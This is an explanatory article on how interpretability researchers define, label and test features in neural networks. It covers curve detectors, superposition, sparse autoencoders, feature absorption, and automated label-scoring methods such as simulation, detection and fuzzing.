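# How interpretability researchers define and label features in neural networks

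## What researchers mean by a feature

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the numbers inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody knows in advance what those weights will do. Researchers therefore try to break a network into parts that a person can understand one at a time. Most of them now work with parts called features, and they give each feature a short label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code".

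A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before it and turns that sum into a single number, its activation. Many networks do this with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron fires only when its sum is positive. For any one input (a patch of an image, or a token, meaning a word or piece of a word), the list of activations of all the neurons in a layer is called the layer's activation vector. If the layer has 512 neurons, the vector is a point in a space of 512 dimensions. A direction in that space is a mixture of neurons, with a fixed weight for each one. Measuring how far an activation vector extends along a direction gives one number. The simplest direction puts all its weight on a single neuron.

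### Curve detectors

The current use of the word "feature" owes much to *Zoom In*, an essay from OpenAI (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). *Zoom In* proposed, as a speculative claim, that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can study them rigorously. Its glossary defines a feature as any scalar function of the input, meaning any function that assigns one number to each input. A *meaningful* feature is one that genuinely responds to a property people can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear.

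Researchers disagreed about whether neural networks contain meaningful features. Some thought it was almost trivially true. Others thought that vision networks respond mainly to texture and local patterns, and that researchers had misinterpreted neurons that seemed to detect objects. Olah and colleagues therefore chose a test case between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepted, and face detectors, which many doubted. They studied a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. These neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation.

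The essay gives seven arguments that the neurons really detect curves. One is based on feature visualization, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. The result is reliably a curve. Every mark in the image is there because it raised the activation, so the neuron can't just be tracking something that tends to accompany curves, such as clocks. An image made this way is an extreme case and may not be typical, so another argument uses dataset examples. The real photographs that make the neuron fire strongly contain curves at the expected orientation, and those that make it fire moderately contain imperfect curves or curves tilted away from that orientation.

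Curves in photographs come with particular colours, objects and backgrounds, so Olah and colleagues also used synthetic images to remove these. They drew curves of many orientations and curvatures on varied backgrounds. The neurons fired only near their expected orientation, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners, so they aren't simply line or corner detectors. Joint tuning then tests whether the neurons belong to one family. When a photograph that excites one neuron is rotated, that neuron's activation fades as the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rises, and this continues through the full 360 degrees. Neurons that each tracked an unrelated pattern wouldn't show this pattern of change.

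The other three arguments use the weights. First, each curve detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the layer before, arranged along the arc of a curve, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. These weights can be read as a procedure for finding curves, and they show no sign of a second major cause of firing. Second, the later neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, so the response to curves is not just a by-product. Third, Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their own account of how it works, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. If the account had been plausible but wrong, they probably would not have.

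The seven arguments do not rule out a second kind of image that also makes the neurons fire, though any such image would have to be rare or produce weaker activations. Many of the smaller incoming weights remain unexplained. The arguments also took a great deal of work, even though the feature is easy to draw. For a neuron that responds to dog heads at any angle, the synthetic examples alone would require a 3D model of a dog.

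The group later split the statement "this neuron detects curves" into separate claims, three of which became standards for other features. Causality means the neuron responds to curves themselves, not to something correlated with them. Generality means it responds to many kinds of curves, whatever their radius, colour or texture. Purity means it has no meaningful second function.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

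A neuron can meet the causality criterion but fail the purity criterion because it responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cats' legs. Feature visualization shows whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as distinct things, rather than a subtle shape they all share. Polysemantic neurons are common in language models too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons also make a network's weights harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

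Olah and colleagues found a neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 that detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom with windows at the top. The next layer has no car neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers called this superposition and explained it as a way for the network to use fewer neurons. Later layers can still recover whether a car or a dog was present, as long as the two don't appear together.

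A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. Activity along one of these directions registers faintly along the others, but this interference seldom matters when features are sparse, because they are seldom active at the same time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five made-up features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were dense, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

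Elhage and colleagues could call superposition the "ground truth" of their toy networks because they had put the five features into the data themselves. Nobody has an equivalent list of features for a language model. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Bricken and colleagues give an example of one. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts the next token perfectly in that quarter of cases and guesses among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses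 between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. The model therefore does better with a polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the meaningful directions don't line up with neurons, researchers need some other way to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network trained on the activation vectors of the model under study. It rewrites each vector as a sum:

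x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the activation vector for one token, b is a constant offset, each dᵢ is a fixed direction of length one, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i on that token, which is never negative. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, computes the activations as fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)ᵢ, where Wₑ and bₑ are learned weights and offsets. Its second half, the decoder, holds the directions and adds up the sum. Writing x̂ for the result, training minimises

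‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

averaged over a very large number of tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which pushes most features to exactly zero on any given token, and the constant λ sets how hard it pushes. The directions need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink its activations, lengthen its directions to compensate, and escape the penalty without becoming any sparser.

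An autoencoder normally has many more directions than the layer has dimensions, so there are endless ways to write the same vector as a sum of them. The penalty also narrows the choice by favoring sums with few active features. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely. The following year, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations.

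### Two senses of "feature"

Neither term in that loss measures meaning. The loss rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding activation vectors from few parts, whether or not those parts correspond to anything a person would recognise. Yet the word "feature" now refers both to these parts and to meaningful concepts. Templeton and colleagues first use it for the meaningful concepts that a network supposedly represents as directions, and a little later for the units of the autoencoder's large inner layer, whatever those units turn out to do.

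The two senses do not always match. In the largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained, roughly 65 percent of the units never fired across a sample of 10 million tokens. These units are features in the technical sense, but they correspond to no concept that anyone could identify. An autoencoder may also miss concepts that the model represents. Chris Olah observed in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that an autoencoder with 13 million working features had found some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. If the model represents each of those as a direction, the autoencoder had missed most of them. Some recent work uses only one of the two senses. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), for example, adopts the technical sense and investigates how such units relate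 to human concepts.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal component, and its content, which is what that component represents. Labeling unit 31164353 of Anthropic's largest autoencoder "Golden Gate Bridge" makes an empirical claim that this vehicle has the bridge as its content. The claim can be false even if the autoencoder works perfectly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with contributors from many laboratories, likewise treats descriptions as hypotheses until they are tested. It divides the work into three steps: decomposing the network, describing the parts, and testing the descriptions. If a description fails its test, either the description was wrong or the network needs to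 be decomposed differently.

One can accept all this and still wonder whether the features were there before anyone looked. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic on whether models are composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They lean a little towards the former, because similar features appeared in a second model trained from a different random starting point. I̶t̶

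 is weaker evidence than it sounds, since both models learned from the same text and an autoencoder could in principle pick up structure in the text that the model makes no use of. They get around the question by asking when a decomposition would be useful, and give three conditions:

1. People can interpret when each feature is active, with a description that holds up on diverse data, including examples made to test it.
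2. People can interpret what each feature does downstream, meaning how a change in its activation affects later layers, and this fits the description of when it is active.
3. The features together explain a significant portion of what the layer does, as measured by the model's loss.

The second condition is especially informative because the autoencoder's training does not use information about downstream effects. If a feature that fires on Arabic script also makes Arabic characters more likely as the next token, the training procedure did not optimize for that agreement.

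None of the conditions requires a single correct decomposition, and Williams and colleagues doubt that one exists. Autoencoders of different sizes split the same activations into coarser or finer features. Researchers often treat this as a defect because they assume that one decomposition must be the true one. Biologists, however, study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. If there is no single correct decomposition, a label can correctly describe a unit in one dictionary even if that unit is not a natural part of the model.

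### Attempts at a definition

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three in 2022. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but this includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a protein-folding model may have discovered that chemists haven't. The third, which they used, counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it. They acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

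Researchers have also loosened the link between features and single directions. In 2024 Olah wrote that earlier work had conflated two ideas: that features are one-dimensional, and that they add and scale linearly. He considered the second far more important. Days of the week may be an exception to the first. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, it may be more natural to describe the days as one multidimensional feature than as seven separate ones.

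Researchers now disagree about whether a feature must have a causal role, as two definitions from 2026 show. Barez and colleagues define a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. They leave open whether the structure is a line, a curved surface or something else. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call a feature "simply a subspace" and leave the question of whether it means anything to further evidence. If a unit fires reliably on a concept but has no effect on how the model handles it, Joshi and colleagues would still call it a feature, but Barez and colleagues would not call it a feature of that concept. Under the stricter definition, a unit labelled only from the inputs that make it fire is only a candidate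 feature, because its causal relevance has not been shown.

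## Labels read from the inputs that make a feature fire

Most labels begin as a guess about what a list of examples has in common. A researcher runs a large body of text through the model, records where the feature fires, and reads the passages on which it fires most strongly. If nearly all of them mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the researcher guesses that the feature responds to mentions of the bridge, then tests the guess on other inputs. Top-activating examples are still the usual starting point, though a language model now often does the guessing. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, takes these examples either from the researchers' own runs of the model or from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing autoencoder features. It uses the resulting labels as brief aids to the reader, not as definitive names.

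First guesses at a label tend to be too broad. One feature of Qwen3-4B, an open model, was automatically labelled as English negative contractions with "n't". *SAGE* (2025) describes a system that tests such labels on new sentences, which showed that the feature responds only to "can't". Some public labels can't be checked against examples. *Follow the Features* (2026) looked up four features and found that three, including one labelled "possessive 's", had no stored activations. The fourth fired on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which didn't clearly fit its description.

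### The Arabic-script feature

Testing a label means measuring both specificity, which is how reliably the concept is present when the feature fires, and sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature fires when the concept is present. A feature labeled "dog" that fires only on poodles would have perfect specificity but poor sensitivity.

Both measurements require some way of finding the concept without using the feature. Bricken and colleagues had an easy way to do this for feature A/1/3450, which they labelled "Arabic script". Arabic letters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, so a program can recognise them. The researchers gave each string *s* the score

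log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

which is positive when the string is more probable in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole.

Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share is 25 percent where the feature is barely active, still nearly 200 times the base rate, and 98 percent where its activation is above 5. When the feature fires on other text, it mostly fires weakly, so Arabic text accounts for most of its total activation.

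The sensitivity of the feature, A/1/3450, is less impressive. In several sampled passages it failed to fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another feature, A/1/3134, fired in exactly those places. When an Arabic character takes up two tokens, A/1/3450 fires only on the second and A/1/3399 fires on the first. Across 40 million tokens, the correlation between A/1/3450's activation and the script score was 0.74. False alarms and misses both lower a correlation, so this figure doesn't show which was the main problem.

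### Base64 and DNA

Bricken and colleagues applied the same test to a feature for base64, a way of writing files as strings of letters, digits, plus signs and slashes. The correlation was only 0.38, which they attribute mostly to the computed score being too broad. Hexadecimal strings, which use only digits and the letters A to F, scored highly as base64, but the autoencoder had a separate feature for them. The base64 feature also misses some base64 text, because another feature covers single digits inside base64 strings.

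The score for a DNA sequence feature had the opposite problem and was too narrow. Its correlation with the feature was 0.8, and in all but two of the sampled disagreements the feature had correctly picked out DNA that the score missed, such as "TGG AGT", where the space broke the pattern. If researchers attributed every disagreement to a flaw in the score, no label could ever fail, so the argument depends on reading the disagreements, which are easy to judge in this case.

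Bricken and colleagues chose these features because a program could recognise the concepts. They had no such program for text about fantasy games, for example, so they had to assess the typical feature by reading.

### Eleven bands of activation

Reading only the top-activating examples can make a polysemantic neuron look clean. Suppose a neuron reaches an activation of 10 on Korean text and 4 on academic citations. Its twenty strongest examples might all be Korean, and a reader would never see the citations. The Anthropic team thought its own earlier work had relied too heavily on such examples. It therefore divided each feature's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal bands and sampled evenly from them. An annotator formed one interpretation from all the bands, then scored each band against it with this rubric:

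- confidence in the interpretation, 0 to 3;
- how well the strongly activating tokens fit it, 0 to 5;
- how well it fits the next tokens that the feature makes more likely, 0 to 3;
- if some of those next tokens don't fit, 1 point when the size of the effect separates them from the ones that do;
- how specific the interpretation is, 0 to 3.

The maximum is 14, because full marks for the next tokens leave nothing for the fourth item to separate.

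Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored 412 bands from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron band scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis. The median feature band scored 12, and the team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. Stronger bands fitted the interpretations better than weaker ones.

Wishful thinking by a blinded scorer is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But Jermyn had helped write the rubric, and without a second annotator we can't tell how much another reader would have agreed. The rubric also has no item for sensitivity, so a feature that fired on only half of all Arabic text could still score 14.

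### The choice of dataset

Sampling the whole range doesn't help if the dataset is too narrow. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples were about historical events, or perhaps were just sentences that began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they were about people taking documents, business cards or walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

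Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top-activating sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the top-activating sets for neurons, but in only 14 percent of the random sets. They also found a pattern in 82 percent of the top-activating sets for randomly chosen directions in activation space, so a clear theme in the top ten sentences is poor evidence that a direction is meaningful. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

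Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along almost any direction therefore tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the top sentences form a different cluster when the dataset changes. They advise testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) instead drew its examples from the Pile, a large collection of varied texts, but acknowledged that the illusion could still occur if all the top examples came from one part of it.

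Bricken and colleagues ran a related check that, unlike that experiment, used a sparse autoencoder. They trained it on a copy of their model with shuffled weights. The autoencoder still produced features for single tokens such as "file" and "nature", but they couldn't find sensible labels for the rest. A single-token label may therefore reflect little more than the text, while richer labels seem to depend on what the model learned.

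Gaps in a dataset can still make the labels of autoencoder features too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If the dataset never contains "Tom" without "Hello" before it, the label will probably be just "Tom", and it will score perfectly when tested on the same dataset. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn labels into text-matching rules, then compared the matches with the features' activations. About half the labels were nearly perfect, and the others were too broad to varying degrees.

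### Rating abstract concepts

By 2024 Anthropic's researchers were labelling features for concepts that no formula could detect. Templeton and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, judge the text instead. It rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and monuments and tourist attractions. The scale that Templeton and colleagues used runs from 0 to 3:

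| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The concept is irrelevant throughout the passage |
| 1 | It is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the context nearby |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

The researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. Strong activations all fitted the labels closely, but specificity fell as activations weakened. The researchers suggest several possible reasons. The strength of an activation may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature may fire weakly on related ideas, as the bridge feature does on other San Francisco landmarks. In either case the label could still be sound. The autoencoder may also have separated the features imperfectly, or features that aren't quite perpendicular may interfere with one another.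 The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations. The ratings aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Templeton and colleagues worry less about weak activations because strong ones influence the model's behaviour most. They chose the four features because they were straightforward to interpret, so the results don't represent the whole dictionary.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" found sensitivity harder to measure, because it requires a fair sample of text about the concept. As a basic check, the paper used the first sentence of Wikipedia's Golden Gate Bridge article in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language.

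### Features that stay silent

Two months later, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson at Anthropic tried a more systematic test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each concept and rated the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. The researchers then checked whether the feature fired anywhere in the most relevant snippets. Too few snippets were about the Golden Gate Bridge to analyse that feature. The other three features mostly didn't fire. The brain-sciences feature missed a passage on axon growth, the transit feature missed a discussion of tunnel-boring machines, and the tourist-attractions feature missed a description of Angkor Wat.

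Other features often fired where these did not. One, for example, tended to fire very close to the word "brain". A family of features may therefore represent the concept, though the researchers could not explain every gap this way.

When a feature fails to fire on text that fits its label, the feature may be unreliable or the label may be too broad. To distinguish the two, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using their labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked for 10 similar ones, and counted how many made the feature fire. They tested 2,061 of the roughly one million features in an autoencoder trained on Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. Most did well. But of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages,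 including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

When a feature failed to fire on a new passage, the quality of the passage does not seem to have been the cause. Human judges called 79 percent of these passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent for real activating passages. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. These figures may be too high, because the method excludes rare features and those that need a long context, which removed 79 percent of the sample in the million-feature autoencoders.

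Features thus fired much more reliably on close imitations of their own examples than Anthropic's three did on text chosen by label. The models and features differ, but broad labels probably explain part of the gap. When Tian and colleagues added automated descriptions to their prompt in early trials, the new passages became less likely to activate the feature. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) offers similar evidence. It examined features that fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence but missed another version. Of the features' labels, 92 percent at least partly described the top-activating examples, but the labelled concept was present in only 58 percent of the missed sentences. In the other cases, something outside the label had made the feature fire.

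### Feature absorption

Some gaps in when a feature fires come from the autoencoder's training. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short". A second feature, specific to that word, fired instead and also carried the information about the first letter. They call this effect "feature absorption".

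The sparsity penalty explains why a "starts with S" feature can fail to fire on "short". Suppose the model represents "short" as s + h, where s stands for "starts with S", h stands for the word itself, and the two directions are perpendicular and of length one. With one feature for each direction, both fire at 1 and the penalty is 2λ, where λ is the penalty per unit of activation. A single feature pointing along (s + h)/√2 can rebuild the same vector by firing at √2, for a penalty of about 1.4λ. The "starts with S" feature must then not fire on "short", which its encoder can achieve with the weights s − h, since these give 1 for s alone and 0 for s + h. Every instance of "short" starts with S, so the reconstruction loses nothing, and training favours this solution because its penalty is lower. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four made-up features. The autoencoder recovered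 them perfectly when they fired independently, but the gap appeared once one feature fired only alongside another.

Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which one concept divides into recognisable parts. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a feature that fires only on apostrophes, but not on those in "we'll" and "don't", which activate other features. A more precise label can describe such a division, but the gaps left by absorption look arbitrary, so a label would have to list them word by word.

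First letters are a good test because researchers know the right answer for every word. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains the usual score with ten cases of a concept. If the main feature fires on seven and other features cover the remaining three, absorption is 30 percent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably understates the problem, since it counts only cases where the main feature does not fire at all and one other feature clearly dominates. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) needs no labels because it builds artificial activations from 16,384 known features, about two thirds of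 them in hierarchies, so researchers can calculate specificity and sensitivity directly.

A list of activating examples cannot reveal absorption, even if it is long and covers the activation bands evenly, because it leaves out the inputs where the feature should have fired but didn't. Chanin and colleagues consider this especially important for features meant to track bias or deception, where a user might assume that there is none because the feature didn't fire.

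## Labels written and scored by language models

Jermyn read a small sample of features by hand, but nobody could do that for millions, so language models now write most labels and usually score them too.

### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure at OpenAI. They applied it to single neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model:

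1. GPT-4 reads passages on which a neuron fires strongly, laid out as a list of tokens with the activation beside each one, and writes a short label.
2. A language model that has the label, but not the activations, predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token of a set of passages.
3. The correlation between the predicted and true activations is the label's simulation score.

According to Bau Lab's summary, *Automated Interpretability*, the team behind the method ran 50,000 texts through the model and used the 20 that activated each neuron most to write its label. A more direct test based on ablation took too much compute, and correlation seemed a reasonable substitute. The team also checked that people preferred high-scoring labels, in case a label was helping the simulator in a way no human could follow.

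OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label based on the neuron's activations, but people still wrote better labels. Some neurons may have no short description, either because they are polysemantic or because they respond to something people have no word for. The labels also describe only what makes a neuron fire. A neuron that fires on full stops might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences, and its label would be the same in either case. Because a label describes only a correlation, even a high-scoring label could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

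Leo Gao, one of the paper's authors, found a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that the labels were too broad. A small example shows how a broad label can score well. Take ten tokens, two of which are "stop", and a feature that fires at 10 on only one of them, the one after "don't". From the label "the word stop", a simulator predicts 10 on both. The true activations have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, the predictions have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, and the covariance is 8. The score is therefore

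8 / (3 × 4) ≈ 0.67

even though the feature fires on only half of the tokens that fit the label. In other words, specificity is perfect and sensitivity is 50 percent. Adding unrelated tokens pushes the score up towards 0.71. Like the "Tom" label, this one gets a perfect score if the test passages don't include the case that would expose it.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the top-scoring 0.6 percent of OpenAI's neuron labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), treating each label as a literal claim about when its neuron fires. When a label implied that its neuron would fire, the neuron did so only 64 percent of the time. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) found that most evaluations still checked labels only against the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly.

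### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation also takes a lot of compute, because the language model has to make a prediction for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed tests that need less compute and treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier. They reasoned that a sparse feature is nearly always at zero, so a label is mostly right if it correctly predicts whether the feature fires at all.

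In detection, a language model reads the label and several passages, then picks the passages on which the feature should fire. If the label is "the tight end position in American football", the model should choose a sentence about the Patriots' tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the label. With the same label, it should accept marks around "tight end" and reject a mark around "about" in a sentence on football coaches. A label that names the right tokens but omits the context in which the feature fires on them can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

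EleutherAI, the open-source research group behind these tests, estimated in July 2024 that simulation with a small OpenAI model cost $4,700 per million features, while detection or fuzzing cost $125. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores.

Neither test reliably catches the "stop" label. EleutherAI's original version of fuzzing used only passages on which the feature fired, even for the wrongly marked examples, so the "stop" on which it fired was always the right token to mark. Detection adds random passages on which the feature doesn't fire, but few of them contain "stop". EleutherAI acknowledged that random passages are a weak test and experimented with harder ones, taken from features with similar directions. It also found by inspection that the language model mostly failed to reject the wrongly marked passages.

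The choice of examples affects both the labels and their scores. OpenAI's scoring passages were a mixture of top-activating and random ones, so for a sparse feature they mainly tested whether the simulator could tell strong activations from zero. Bricken and colleagues instead sampled from the whole range of activations, as they had for human scoring, both for the examples that Claude read when writing a label and for half of those on which they tested it. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from top examples alone were concise but missed much of what the feature fired on at lower strengths, while labels written from examples spread evenly over the range were sometimes too broad to be informative.

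### Labels on Neuronpedia

Most people who look up a feature use Neuronpedia, where they can search more than 50 million features and other vectors. A feature's page shows the passages that activate it most strongly, how often it fires, and its logit weights, which measure how much it directly raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Visitors can also enter their own text to see whether the feature fires.

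Neuronpedia records the method used for each label, the language model that wrote it, and the account that requested it. Its page for one feature in the open model Llama 3.1 8B has two labels. A bot requested the first, which GPT-4o mini wrote using OpenAI's method: "sentences that explain the purpose of a document". A user requested the second, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote using EleutherAI's method. It describes explanatory or instructional text that guides readers through information. The tokens whose likelihood the feature raises most include "explanation", "basic" and "understanding", which fit the second label at least as well as the first.

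Until 2025, Neuronpedia's main labelling method was OpenAI's, which doesn't use logit weights. In June of that year, Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced one that also gives the language model the tokens with the highest logit weights and the tokens immediately after each peak activation. Lin, who created the site, wanted labels for features that seem to be about the next token instead of the current one. The old method had labelled one such feature "citation numbers", even when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the label. In the feature's top examples, the token after the peak was always "8", and the new method labelled it "say 8". For another feature, the old label was a mixture of locations, political words and code. The tokens this feature raised most were all cities, so the new method labelled it "cities".

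The only evidence for the label "Say 8" is that an 8 came next in the text, although the label sounds like a description of what the feature does. Lin notes that the feature's top logit weights were unrelated to the number. Testing whether the feature makes the model produce an 8 would require an experiment on the model.

Labels from the new method still depend on which model writes them. The recent examples on Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page include a Gemma feature that Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled "con" and GPT-4.1 nano labelled "science/tech". Both labels appear beside the same top passage, about a study population that was "non-consecutively included". A label by OpenAI's o3 includes what look like the model's working notes: "TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS mostly photography terms → photo captions".

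### Scoring without reading the label

A good score is evidence for a label only if it would be hard to get without the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random GPT-2 features. In these runs, the passages on which a feature fires are 17 tokens long and cut around the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token 91 percent of the time. The other passages have marks in random positions, almost never on the ninth token.

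Chen therefore tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on firing and non-firing passages, was 0.979. The language models given the labels scored 0.838. A second rule used only the number of marks, which averaged 3.6 in non-firing passages and 1.9 in firing ones, and scored 0.969.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the site's code and had to infer which version of the code the site had used. If the marks on non-firing passages had instead been placed uniformly at random, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically clear. The mark-counting rule doesn't depend on this assumption.

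The language models may not have used either cue. They rarely followed the ninth-token rule when it gave the wrong answer, though each model had only 16 such items. Their accuracy tended to be higher on features where counting marks worked well, and Chen leaves open whether they used that cue. He also did not find that the cropping changes which features score best. A commercial model called Jev ran simulation on 49 features, first with Neuronpedia's snippets and then with longer passages cut at random points. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, although the average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331. With only one scorer and 49 features, the test could have missed a modest change in the ranking.

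On the randomly cut passages, giving Jev the wrong feature's label lowered its score to 0.013, so the labels carry information. But a score means little without a label-free rule to compare it with, and this is also true of OpenAI's original data. Across 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's simulations had an average score of 0.160. The published files list each neuron's five top-activating passages first, and a label-free rule that predicts firing throughout those five passages scores 0.227. GPT-4 couldn't have used this rule because it wasn't shown the order.

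### Labels for random networks

Another control repeats the labelling and scoring on a network with everything it learned removed. Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights and found sensible labels only for single-token features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check with automated scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

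In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained network. The test could still detect a complete lack of structure, since scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

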